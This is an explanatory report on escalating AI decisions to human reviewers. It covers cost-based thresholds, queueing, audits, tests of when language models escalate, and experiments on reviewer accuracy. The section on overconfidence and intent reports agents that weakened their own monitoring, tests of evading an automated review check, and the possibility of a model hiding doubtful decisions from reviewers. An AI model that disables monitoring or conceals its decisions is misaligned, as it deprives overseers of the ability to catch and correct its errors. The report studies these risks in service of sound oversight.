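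Suppose reviewers have time for only one of two batches of 100 yes-or-no cases. In the first, the AI gets 45 wrong and reviewers would get 40 wrong. In the second, the AI gets 15 wrong and reviewers would get one wrong. A confidence threshold sends reviewers the first batch, which prevents a net five errors, while the optimal rule sends them the second and prevents 14. If the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, they would override 49% of the AI's decisions in the first batch and about 16% in the second, so switching to the optimal rule would cut the override rate by about two thirds.

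The cut-off depends on the mix of cases, the review budget and the AI model, so it may need to move when any of them changes. A small simulation by Okati and colleagues shows the effect of changing the model. The average loss was 0.0053 when the model decided every case and 0.0020 when people took the cases that suited them. Retraining the model to focus on the cases it would keep, and updating the routing rule to match, reduced the loss to 0.0009. When the retrained model kept the old routing rule, the loss was 0.0031, higher than the 0.0020 before retraining.

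They also tested their method on 24,783 tweets, which it sorted into hate speech, offensive language and neither, and on 10,000 images of galaxies. They tried several limits on the share of cases people could take, and the error rate was lowest with limits of up to 80% for the tweets and 60% for the galaxies. Those shares probably make people look more accurate than they are, because the researchers treated the label most human annotators had chosen as the correct one.

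The rule is hard to apply because nobody knows how large either loss will be on a new case. The researchers trained a second model to imitate the rule, using past cases that had both a correct label and human answers. An organisation that has only reviewed low-confidence cases has no such answers for the others.

### Using the time that automation frees

Lowering a threshold gives reviewers more time for the cases that remain. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) studied photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors check for diabetic damage. Individual doctors made errors on about 5.5% of the images and an algorithm on 4%. Dividing the images between them reduced the error rate to about 3.5%.

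Part of the gain came from giving each image to either the algorithm or doctors, depending on which did better on it. The algorithm made no errors on the 44% of images ranked most suitable for automation, while doctors were more reliable on about 5% of images. The rest of the gain came from using the doctors' freed time on the remaining images. If doctors have time for 1,000 readings of 1,000 images and the algorithm takes half the images, they can give each of the other 500 two readings. The researchers simulated this with grades several doctors had already given each image, so the result doesn't show how doctors would behave if their workload changed.

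Suppose the insurer reviews bands C and D plus 5,000 typical claims from band B. Its reviewers override 2,960 of the 20,000 decisions they review, or 14.8%. The insurer then stops reviewing band B and gives every claim in band D a second reading, which catches 80% of the errors that the first reading missed. The band B reviews corrected 160 errors, whereas the second readings correct 320. The override rate rises to 20.8% of reviewed cases, and uncorrected errors fall from 1,840 to 1,680. The rate per decision also rises, from 2.96% to 3.12%, although the threshold went down. The formula in the previous section rules out such a rise only if the reviewers' detection rate stays the same.

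Reviewing band C once corrects 12 errors per 100 reviews, compared with 6.4 for rereading band D, so the insurer should not stop reviewing band C to make time for rereading band D.

### Backlogs and unreliable periods

A salaried review team has limited hours, and each case it takes on delays the ones behind it. The cost rule leaves out this delay because it assigns each review a fixed price. Suppose one reviewer needs an average of ten minutes per case, and arrivals and review times vary at random. Under a standard queueing formula, the average wait is 40 minutes when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, 90 minutes at 90% and more than three hours at 95%, and at 100% the queue grows without limit.

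*SARC* (2026), a governance framework for AI agents, concludes that an organisation can't set an escalation rule independently of its staffing. If the expected wait for review is longer than the period in which an action can still be undone, the framework calls for more reviewers, fewer escalations or a default refusal.

Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, work out how a threshold should respond to a backlog. They use a risk score, which falls as confidence rises. Cases above the threshold go to people, so raising the threshold reduces escalations. If the score is the probability of error, a risk threshold of 0.05 is equivalent to a confidence threshold of 0.95.

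When a case arrives, the system knows two things, which together make up its state. One is *q*, the number of cases waiting or under review. The other is *θ*, the AI's current level of reliability, which switches at random between normal and degraded. V(q, θ) stands for the total cost to be expected from that state onwards if the system always chooses optimally. The best policy escalates a case with risk score *s* when

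expected cost of automating(s, θ) ≥ c + [V(q + 1, θ) − V(q, θ)]

The term in square brackets is the shadow price of capacity, the future cost of adding one more case to the queue. In the earlier example, a review that cost $40 might consist of $10 for the reviewer's time and a shadow price of $30. In the model, each additional case in the queue costs at least as much as the one before it, so the shadow price rises as the backlog grows, and the optimal policy reserves reviewers for riskier cases. The override rate among reviewed cases would then be higher in busy weeks, even if the AI was no worse.

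A drop in the AI's reliability has two opposing effects. Automating any given case becomes more dangerous, which is a reason to escalate more. But if the bad period is likely to last, many risky cases are still to come, so places in the queue become more valuable, which is a reason to escalate less. Wang and Rachev prove that the policy should escalate more at any given backlog if the first effect is always at least as large as the second. A manager can't easily check this condition, because the second effect depends on *V*, which comes from solving the model. Wang and Rachev also don't show that their own simulation meets the condition. In the simulation, degraded reliability adds nothing to the cost of automating a case with a risk score of zero, so the condition holds only if degraded reliability never raises the shadow price. However, the computed policy did escalate more when reliability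 was degraded.

When reliability drops during a backlog, the escalation threshold can stay the same because lower reliability pushes it up while costlier reviews push it down. Suppose an error costs $200, a review costs $40, and the AI's true error rate becomes twice what its confidence implies. The confidence threshold should then rise from 0.80 to 0.90. If the extra escalations lengthen the queue until a review costs $80, the threshold should return to 0.80, even though the AI would be making twice as many mistakes on the cases it decided alone.

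If an organisation requires people to review every case above a certain risk, and those cases arrive faster on average than the team can handle them, the queue keeps growing. The organisation then has to hire reviewers, accept fewer cases or relax its standard.

The simulation is weaker evidence for the policy than its 55% saving suggests. Ten cases arrive each minute, and five reviewers finish 1.2 each, so their capacity is 6 a minute, though the paper gives it as 7.5. The average cost was 58.4 with a fixed threshold, 27.0 with one that responded only to the backlog and 26.1 with the optimal policy, so nearly all the saving came from responding to the backlog. But with the fixed threshold, the system held only 0.22 cases on average, which means it escalated fewer than 3% of arrivals, so the saving is measured against a system that hardly used its reviewers.

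Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues (2026) found in *PixSim* that a review rule that responds to the queue is not always better. They simulated fraud checks on Pix, Brazil's instant payment system, where a suspicious transfer goes through if nobody reviews it within 30 minutes by day or 60 at night. With six analysts, a fixed rule lost 12% of the money at risk and a queue-aware rule lost 22%. With three analysts, both lost about 32%. The fixed rule could also block the most suspicious payments without review, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of responding to the queue.

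With three analysts, 77% of the fixed rule's alerts expired unreviewed, compared with 12% for the queue-aware rule. Expired alerts can distort an override rate. If analysts override 20% of the cases they open but 77% of alerts expire, a bank that divides overrides by all alerts will report 4.6%. Staffing can change the share of alerts that expire even if the threshold stays the same. In a simulation with six analysts, scheduling the same total hours to match the daily pattern of payments cut expired alerts from 52% to 2%.

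### Costs and error rates that nobody has measured

Each of these rules is optimal only for the costs entered into it. If a wrongly refused claim costs the insurer $200 but the customer $2,000, a $10 review justifies a threshold of 0.95 when the rule uses the insurer's cost and 0.995 when it uses the customer's. The organisation also partly determines the cost of a review. A company that halves its review team lengthens the queue, and can then cite the higher cost of a review as a reason to escalate less. American regulators have penalised a bank for setting its alerts to match its staffing.

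The rules also require the AI's error rate on cases that nobody reviews, which an override log can't supply. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that even past random checks can't guarantee that the current error rate is below a given limit without an assumption about how the rate changes over time.

Random checks are still useful if the AI's reliability changes slowly, but their results need weighting. Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* that a simple average of selectively reviewed cases can stay wrong however many cases people review. If the insurer checks a random 5% of the AI's confident decisions, each error it finds there should count as 20 errors.

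*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) uses this weighting to set the threshold. People review every case below the threshold and a random few above it. Each error found above the threshold raises it sharply, while each error found below lowers it slightly. Suppose the organisation wants no more than 10% of errors to escape review and spot-checks 5% of cases above the threshold. An error found by a spot check then moves the threshold 170 times as far as one found below it. Over enough errors, the share that escapes approaches the target even if the confidence scores are badly calibrated. This guarantee assumes that reviewers never miss an error.

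Some reviews are worth doing mainly because they produce labels the AI can learn from. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, point out that a post that skips review produces no label. Their algorithm weighs the harm of leaving a post unreviewed against the number of similar posts already waiting. It also sends reviewers some posts because it has too little data on that type, but it keeps at most one of these waiting at a time.

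Random checks use the same reviewers as ordinary escalations. Deng simulated this shared workload on records of online payments, automating only where the checks gave enough evidence that fraud among approved payments was below 2%. When 5% of payments were checked at random, people reviewed 27.0% of all payments, counting both checks and escalations. Checking 10% reduced the total to 23.2%, because the extra evidence allowed more automation, but checking 30% raised it to 37.6%.

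These totals are based on a constant fraud rate among approved payments. With 10% of payments checked, the evidence supported automating 84.4% of payments. When Deng allowed for the fraud rate having risen by up to 0.05 percentage points a day since the checks, that share fell to 5.4%.

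## Tests of when language models choose to escalate

An organisation can use the cost rule to decide where to set a threshold. A language model that chooses when to escalate to a person has no threshold setting, so researchers have to infer its threshold from its behaviour.

### Inferring a threshold from behaviour

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested when eight models from four families choose to escalate, using records of real human decisions. The models predicted whether hotel guests would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. A prediction counted as right if it matched what people had done. For the loans and comments, this is close to measuring whether a human reviewer would override the model.

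Each test had two turns. First the model read a case and made a prediction, with a sentence of reasoning. Then it saw its prediction again and chose either to implement it or to escalate to a person. Most prompts contained a signal, a sentence giving the accuracy of a simple statistical rule on similar cases. For a loan, the signal might be that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The researchers varied the signal to see how often a model escalated at each level of expected accuracy.

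All eight models escalated less as the expected accuracy rose, but some escalated far more than others at the same accuracy. To compare them, the researchers fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates and found the accuracy at which the line crossed 50%. They call this accuracy the implicit threshold.

| Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
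| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% |

A threshold above 100% means the fitted escalation rate was still above 50% at perfect accuracy. The fit is only approximate because several models' escalation rates did not fall steadily. The larger Qwen model had a higher threshold than the smaller one, while GPT-5-mini had a much lower threshold than the smaller GPT-5-nano.

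None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the prompts did not include the cost of an error or a review. If an error cost four times as much as a review, the best threshold would be 75%, and no model's threshold was within five percentage points of that.

The researchers then removed the signal, so each model had to rely on its own estimate of its accuracy. For example, if a model escalated 30% of loans both without a signal and with a signal that implied 85% accuracy, they would infer that it estimated its own accuracy at 85%. By this measure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case (66%). Their average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual average accuracy was between 75% and 80%.

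GPT-5-mini's average estimate of its own accuracy was 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%, but the average hid large errors in both directions. The model underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 percentage points on some loans and overestimated it by as much as 27 points on some Wikipedia comments. A company using it for both jobs could send too many loans and too few comments to human review, and no single correction to the threshold would fix both problems.

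These figures could overstate overconfidence because they rest on the assumption that a signal affects escalation only by changing the model's estimate of its accuracy. A sentence about accuracy may also prompt more escalation by drawing attention to the possibility of error. A model would then escalate less without the signal even if it estimated its own accuracy correctly.

### Costs, reasoning and training

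Telling a model how bad a wrong answer is can help it decide when to escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju added a line to the prompt stating that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, then measured how often two models made the choice that a 75% threshold requires.

| Prompt and setting | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Cost line only | 63.9% | 75.8% |
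| More reasoning only | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

For Qwen3.5-9B, neither change did much alone. With more reasoning, its predictions improved but it escalated less, so it still implemented many decisions that it should have escalated. An organisation that turns on a reasoning mode to get better answers may also shrink its review queue. The figures for the runs with more reasoning are less precise because they used 50 scenarios per condition, against 250 for the others.

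Training worked better than prompting. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that showed how to read the accuracy from the signal and then apply the cost rule step by step. After training, the model made the right choice every time in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and prompt wording, and 98.3% of the time in the twelfth. It scored 100% even on film ratings, which were not in the training data.

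Most of that success depended on the signal. Without it, the trained model did the same arithmetic with an accuracy figure it made up, usually between 75% and 85%. Its score dropped to about 84% across all cost ratios, and to between 48% and 68% when an error cost four times as much as a review. The right threshold at that ratio is 75%, so a small error in the made-up figure can reverse the decision. Training taught the model to apply the cost rule but not to estimate how likely it was to be right, and few real cases come with a reliable accuracy figure.

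### Replacing one model with another

Suppose the insurer from the earlier sections lets a language model decide claims and choose which ones to escalate. Its first model has an implicit threshold of 91%, like GPT-5-nano's, so it escalates bands C and D, where its decisions are right 85% and 60% of the time. The insurer then switches to a model with a threshold of 81%, like Qwen3.5-397B's. Assume that the second model makes the same decision as the first on every claim, that both models know their own accuracy, and that each threshold is a sharp cut-off.

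Band C is now left out of human review, just as it was when the insurer lowered its threshold to save on review. The override rate again rises to 32% of reviewed claims and another 1,200 errors go uncorrected, but this time the insurer's records would show only a change of model. With GPT-5-mini's threshold of 53%, even band D would go unreviewed. The log would then contain no overrides, and all 4,800 errors would go uncorrected.

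The change would be less abrupt with real models, because they do not go from never escalating to always escalating at one point. Each model would escalate some confident decisions and implement some doubtful ones. Before switching models, the insurer could check for a shift by running both on the same past claims and comparing which ones they escalate. It would not need to know which decisions were right.

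The insurer has to compare the cases that reach people. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a live trial of a redesigned customer-service assistant. Responses that routed a customer to a human on request fell from 5.60% to 3.08% of all responses, and those that offered a human fell from 9.56% to 2.49%. Yet the rate at which customers were handed to staff barely changed, from 8.56% to 8.20%. Anyone estimating staff workload from the assistant's offers would have expected a large drop. The steady handoff rate is some evidence that the new assistant was not keeping customers from staff, although the customers handed over could have been different ones.

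### Newer models, with and without tools

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, on 156 short scenarios in which an AI agent might delete a file, change a calendar or buy something. In the main version, the model sees a proposed action and chooses to act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. In a second version, it must carry out 48 of the scenarios as tasks, using simulated tools. It can still stop and ask the user, but the tasks include no proposed action or mention of permission.

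Every model asked less often when it had to do the task. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate of asking fell from 47.5% of trials to 4.2%, and Gemini 3.6 Flash's fell from 40.0% to 6.7%. The two test conditions differ in several ways, so the experiment cannot show why the rates fell.

The drop could mislead a company choosing between models. When judging proposed actions, Flash-Lite looked the most cautious of the ten. It chose to act in 20.2% of the scenarios where most of the human annotators would not have, compared with 54.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But with tools, Flash-Lite stopped to ask in 10 of 240 runs and Sol in 38. Claude Sonnet 5 asked most often, in 48. If a company replaced Sonnet 5 with Flash-Lite because of its judgments of proposed actions, staff might receive about a fifth as many questions.

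Two models can also ask equally often but about different things. Opus 4.8 stopped to ask in 39 of the 240 runs, almost the same number as Sol. But in the version where models judged a proposed action, raising the stakes cut the share of trials in which the model acted by 100 percentage points for Opus 4.8 and 12 for Sol. These figures come from the few pairs of scenarios that differed only in their stakes, since more than half of the pairs meant to isolate stakes or reversibility had changed something else too. If the models differ this much when they use tools, Opus 4.8 would send people mainly high-stakes cases, and Sol would send a more ordinary mix.

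The wording of the question also matters. Pochampally presented the same choice in five equivalent formats. The share of trials in which a model acted varied across formats by 4.2 percentage points for Opus 4.8 and by 52.5 for GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model. For some models, rewriting the prompt could therefore move the implicit threshold as much as replacing the model.

Written rules made the models' behaviour much more predictable. When a policy stated which actions needed approval, the three models Pochampally tested this way made between 97.3% and 100% of decisions correctly, and all six of their mistakes were unnecessary questions. The fine-tuned Qwen model similarly did well when it was given a stated accuracy. Models can apply an escalation rule well when they are given the information it depends on, and they differ most when they have to supply that information themselves. An organisation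 can limit how much a change of model affects escalation by writing down which actions always go to a person.

### How often coding agents stop, and how often people stop them

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how often Claude Code, the company's coding agent, consulted people in real use rather than in laboratory tests. Across 500,000 sessions in late 2025 and early 2026, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which suggests that how often it asks depends partly on difficulty. Anthropic cautions that the agent may still stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

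Experienced users interrupted Claude Code in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. Over a similar span of experience, the share of sessions in which people let the agent take every action without approval rose from about 20% to more than 40%. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action, so a new user can refuse a bad one. Someone who has turned off those requests has to interrupt instead. Some of the correction had probably moved from the approval prompt to the interruption, so the higher interruption rate does not mean that the agent made more mistakes for experienced users.

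Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The success rate is a separate measure and suggests that the AI improved, though Claude itself classified which sessions had succeeded. Staff may also have watched less closely, and these figures don't show how much of the fall was due to each cause.

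Many of these contacts are not overrides. An agent that asks for a password has made no decision for the user to reverse. Only 11% of Claude Code's stops were requests for approval or confirmation, while 35% offered a choice between approaches and 12% asked for credentials or access. Of the interruptions by people, 32% were to supply technical context or corrections, and 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Pochampally found a similar mixture in the tool tests, where 120 of the 227 questions from eight models were simple requests for permission. If a company calculated the override rate by dividing refusals by all questions, an agent that asked for more passwords would have a lower rate.

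Human involvement also seems to be less common on harder work. On Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build agents, people had some involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the classifier sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Triage by confidence would normally involve people more on harder work, but approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them.

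A new release can change these habits for everyone who uses the agent. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model, Astra fills routine gaps from context and asks questions when the answer could change the outcome. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, it can keep working while it waits for a reply. If nobody replies, it proceeds on assumptions where that seems appropriate but holds back on consequential decisions. Some questions will therefore go unanswered, like the payment alerts that expired in the Pix simulation. An organisation that logs every question as a reviewed case would record the agent's assumptions as decisions that a person had let stand.

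### Overconfidence and intent

A model that chooses when to escalate partly controls how much of its work people see, and overconfidence can keep its mistakes from reaching them. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* simulates this with its junior agent, which updates its estimated chance of success as it works and hands over if the estimate falls too low, a method the paper calls Bayesian self-escalation. When 30% of the agent's failures looked like successes to the agent, the accuracy of the final answers fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The escalation rate also fell, from 47% to 37%, so a manager who saw only that rate might think the agent needed less help.

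The same paper includes a small test on 257 programming tasks. A small model solved 62.3% of them alone. The pair solved 74.7% when a rule passed 37% of tasks to a larger model, usually less than a third of the way through. The larger model failed on 43 of the 97 tasks that the small one had failed, so even perfect escalation would have left a sixth of all the tasks unsolved.

A model that hid doubtful decisions to avoid being overruled could produce the same override log as an overconfident one. Experiments could help tell them apart. An overconfident model should escalate correctly once it has an accurate estimate of its error rate and a clear rule. If a model with both still withheld cases, mainly when it had reason to expect the reviewer to disagree, overconfidence would not explain the pattern. Neither DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju nor Pochampally varied how likely the reviewer was to object,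 so their results are not evidence of intent. The gap between what models chose when judging an action and what they did with tools is not evidence of intent either, because the tasks were different.

Developers have tested more direct interference with review. In an internal evaluation by OpenAI, Astra never tried to get around a refusal from Auto-review, an automated check on its coding agent's actions, even when the check was deliberately easy to evade and the task was impossible without evading it. But an agent can respect a refusal and still weaken oversight in another way. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had taken routine coding instructions as permission to weaken monitoring. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no "satisfying explanation" yet.

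Misreading an instruction is a different fault from overconfidence, and better confidence scores would not correct it. Denying agents access to change their own monitoring would help whatever the cause. A model's written reasoning can offer clues to why it acted, but that reasoning may be getting harder to monitor. OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's in tests where the models were told to evade monitoring.

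Below-threshold testing can still measure the errors a model fails to escalate, though it does not establish why. It detects both mistakes the model was overconfident about and mistakes it concealed, provided the evidence people check is sound. The model must not be able to influence which decisions enter the sample or predict which ones people will check.

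## Experiments on reviewers who see only the cases AI sends them

In the insurer example, reviewers catch 80% of the AI's mistakes regardless of queue length or what they know about how a claim reached them. Real reviewers may see the AI's answer, know that its confidence was low, or get used to it being right. Experiments show that each of these can change how many mistakes people catch.

### Showing people the AI's answer

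Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, used photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. An AI system judged whether each photograph contained an animal, and deferred to a person when its score fell in a range where people were more likely than the AI to be right. On past photographs, the AI had been right 97.2% of the time and individual volunteers 96.1%. The system deferred on about 1% of photographs, and the AI was right on only 58% of those.

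The researchers recruited 198 people online and gave each 80 deferred images, chosen so that the AI was right on half. For each image, people were given one of four levels of information: nothing about the AI, the AI's prediction, notice that it had deferred, or both. When told nothing about the AI, people classified 58.4% of the images correctly.

Showing people the prediction lowered their accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%. The drop was largest on images that the AI had misclassified. People who saw only the prediction got 41.9% of these right, compared with 50.6% in the other conditions. Because there are only two possible answers, a right answer on one of these images is an override, so the detection rate fell by about nine percentage points.

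Seeing the prediction also prevented some mistaken overrides and, compared with no message, raised people's accuracy by 5.1 points on images the AI had classified correctly. Per 100 images, people made about four fewer justified overrides and two or three fewer mistaken ones. Their rate of disagreement with the AI fell from about 42% to 35%, which would look on a dashboard as if the AI had improved.

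People and the AI tended to struggle with the same images. Without seeing the AI's prediction, participants were right on 66.3% of the images that the AI got right and 50.5% of those it got wrong. Seeing the prediction also swayed participants more when they were unsure, raising their agreement with the AI by 11.6 points on low-confidence judgements and 4.5 points on high-confidence ones. An insurer's reviewers might likewise catch fewer than 80% of the errors in band D, where the AI is least confident, and more than 80% in band B.

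Poor AI predictions mislead professionals too. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians in nine American states written cases based on 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have one or more of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or none of them, and each condition had its own treatment. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it.

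The AI scored each condition separately, for a total of 135 predictions. The researchers selected 28, about 90% of which were wrong. They randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every prediction. The other 134 clinicians saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of those 28. On the decisions those 28 predictions concerned, clinicians were correct 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw the predictions, so they overrode only about half of the AI's mistakes.

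### Hiding the answer and saying so

If bad predictions mislead people, one remedy is to hide them and tell the reviewer that the AI has deferred. In the Serengeti experiment, this worked best of the four options, raising accuracy from 58.4% to 61.9%. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people took the message as a sign that the image was hard and concentrated more, although the experiment did not record how long people spent on the images. The participants did not know that the AI had deferred on all 80 images, so the message made some images stand out. It might soon stop having that effect in a queue where every case carries the same message.

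Hiding the predictions helped the clinicians less.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

When the AI's predictions were withheld, clinicians gave about as many unneeded treatments as they had without AI. But they missed as many needed treatments as clinicians who saw the predictions, which were mostly wrong.

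Jabbour and colleagues offer two explanations. Clinicians may have taken the missing AI score to mean that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had to confirm that it did not mean this before they could continue. Or the scores still on screen for the other conditions may have distracted them. The second explanation could not apply to the Serengeti images, where reviewers had only one question to answer, and this may be why the deferral message helped there.

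With AI, the share of needed treatments that clinicians missed rose by 13 percentage points among the 181 who had never used a decision support tool in their practice, and by two points among the 78 who had. That suggests training could help, but the study was too small to test the difference between the groups. The experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians, which might explain their results. Because everyone treated the patients without AI first, practice or fatigue could account for some of the change.

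An insurer could have the same problem if its AI approved four items on a vet's invoice and deferred the fifth to a reviewer. The reviewer might assume that the AI had found nothing wrong with the fifth item. If the reviewer then paid a charge that the policy excluded, the log would not show a missed override, because the AI had given no answer to override.

### When people should leave the AI's decision alone

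Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, measured which cases people decide better than an AI. They asked online participants to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web, and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. For each statement, they also saw *x*, GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that it was true, after the researchers had calibrated that estimate.

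V(x) is the probability that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing *x*. An AI that decides alone calls the statement true if *x* is above 0.5 and false if it is below, so it is right with probability *x* or 1 − x, whichever is larger. It should therefore decide alone whenever

V(x) < max(x, 1 − x)

In the first stage of the experiment, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the AI's 73.3%, but people and the AI did well on different statements. Where *x* was 0.5 and the AI was guessing, people were right 62% of the time. Where *x* was below 0.33 or above 0.69, they would have done better by copying the AI.

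V(x) also shows whether overrides improve accuracy. When there are two possible answers, people's accuracy equals the AI's accuracy plus the share of cases with justified overrides, minus the share with mistaken ones. In a later test, people were right on 78% of statements for which the AI's average probability was 0.81. Mistaken overrides therefore outnumbered justified ones by about three per 100 statements. If a manager pressed these reviewers to prove they were paying attention by overriding confident decisions more often, their accuracy could fall.

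The main reason was that people trusted their own judgement too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while giving the AI's information its proper weight would add only 0.1. Professionals may differ. In an earlier study by Agarwal, Moehring and others, radiologists gave too little weight to the AI but were not overconfident in their own judgement.

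In the second stage, 2,000 new participants tried five designs, judging eight statements under each. The accuracy figures include the statements that the AI decided alone.

| Who decides | What people see of the AI's probability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases, people the rest | The exact figure | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases, people the rest | Only the average for their cases | 74.7% |
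| People decide everything | One of three levels | 72.5% |
| People decide everything | The exact figure | 72.3% |
| People decide everything | Only the average for all cases | 68.9% |

Automating the confident cases worked best because it stopped people from overruling the AI where it was usually right. On the remaining cases, showing people the AI's probability made almost no difference because it was too close to 50% to help much.

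The AI's advice also reduced effort. When people decided everything, showing them the exact probability cut the average time per statement from 48.3 to 44.6 seconds, and the share of statements for which they used an outside source from 69% to 63%. Most of the time saved was on statements the AI was confident about. People spent 7.0 seconds less when *x* was above 0.75, but only 1.0 second less when it was between 0.25 and 0.75. In the first stage, they spent about 40% less time on a statement when *x* was 1 than when it was 0.5.

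This did little harm to accuracy. The researchers estimate that the information people gathered themselves was almost as reliable as before, with the largest drop, 2.7 percentage points, on statements the AI rated very likely to be false. Effort can fall further in other settings. Agarwal and colleagues cite an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which more precise AI assessments reduced recruiters' effort by nearly 40%. Radiologists may also put in less effort when they read scans that an AI has marked as normal.

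The experiment also tested whether people behave differently once the confident cases are removed. The researchers used the results of people who judged every kind of statement to predict that the best design would be 74.8% accurate. It was 74.9% accurate, so people seem to have judged the uncertain statements about as well when they saw nothing else. This supports the arithmetic's assumption that reviewers' behaviour is fixed, but only where the AI's mistakes are common in both queues. The AI alone would have been wrong on about 27% of all the statements and between 31% and 50% of the uncertain ones.

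Reviewers may also need to know how the AI chose their cases. Suppose the AI accepts every statement to which it gives a probability above 0.58 of being true, and sends people the rest without showing them its probabilities. The remaining statements are much more likely to be false. Agarwal and colleagues did not test this design, but they predict that people who know this would judge 65.3% of the remaining statements correctly, compared with 61.2% if they judged as though they were still seeing the full mix.

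Human review adds less accuracy when the AI is better. In a revision of August 2026, Agarwal and colleagues replaced GPT-4o's probabilities with those of GPT-5.6 Sol. The best design then sent people far fewer statements than before, though still a substantial share, and was only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide them all. This estimate assumes that people would respond to a probability from the new model as they had to the same probability from the old one.

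### Overriding a faulty score

Reviewers can more easily catch an AI's mistakes when they have information it lacks. Staff at the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report's risk from 1 to 20. The tool marks the riskiest reports as a "mandatory screen-in", which staff need a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

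For a time, a technical fault fed the tool wrong data, often by replacing entries in a family's records with zeros, so some of the scores on screen were wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a study of 11,802 reports, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had seen and done.

Staff declined to investigate 34% of the reports marked as mandatory, and 43% of those that would not have been marked if the data had been correct, even though each refusal needed a supervisor's approval. Staff also noticed scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. The results of the investigations mostly supported their decisions. Social workers accepted more than half of the underscored families for services, compared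 with 15% of the other families they investigated in that range.

The staff had heard the call, could look up the family's records in the county's own system, and had learned the job before the tool arrived. De-Arteaga and colleagues think all three helped but could not test them separately. People who join after such a tool is in place may never learn to work without it. The 43% is also only roughly a detection rate, because a score counted as "wrong" if it differed from the recalculated score. Most of the differences were small, and the recalculated score could itself be a poor guide to a child's safety.

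In Allegheny County, staff reviewed every report in the study, whatever its score. If software had closed the low-scoring reports automatically, staff would never have seen the families whose risk it had underestimated. They would still have overridden 43% of the false mandatory flags.

The fault also raised the override rate because staff rejected false flags more often than correct ones. An unexplained rise in overrides is therefore a good reason to check an AI's input data.

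### Missing errors because they are rare

People miss things more often when there is rarely anything to find, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports that people searching for targets in the original laboratory experiment (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) missed 7% of them when a target appeared in 50% of trials, 16% when one appeared in 10%, and 30% when one appeared in 1%.

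Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, describes two likely reasons people miss targets more often when they are rare. People demand more evidence before they report a target, which reduces both false alarms and correct detections, and they give up sooner when they have found nothing. Another proposed cause is that people answer "no" so often that they do it again out of habit before they can stop themselves. An undo button might help with these habitual misses, but not with a search that ended too early.

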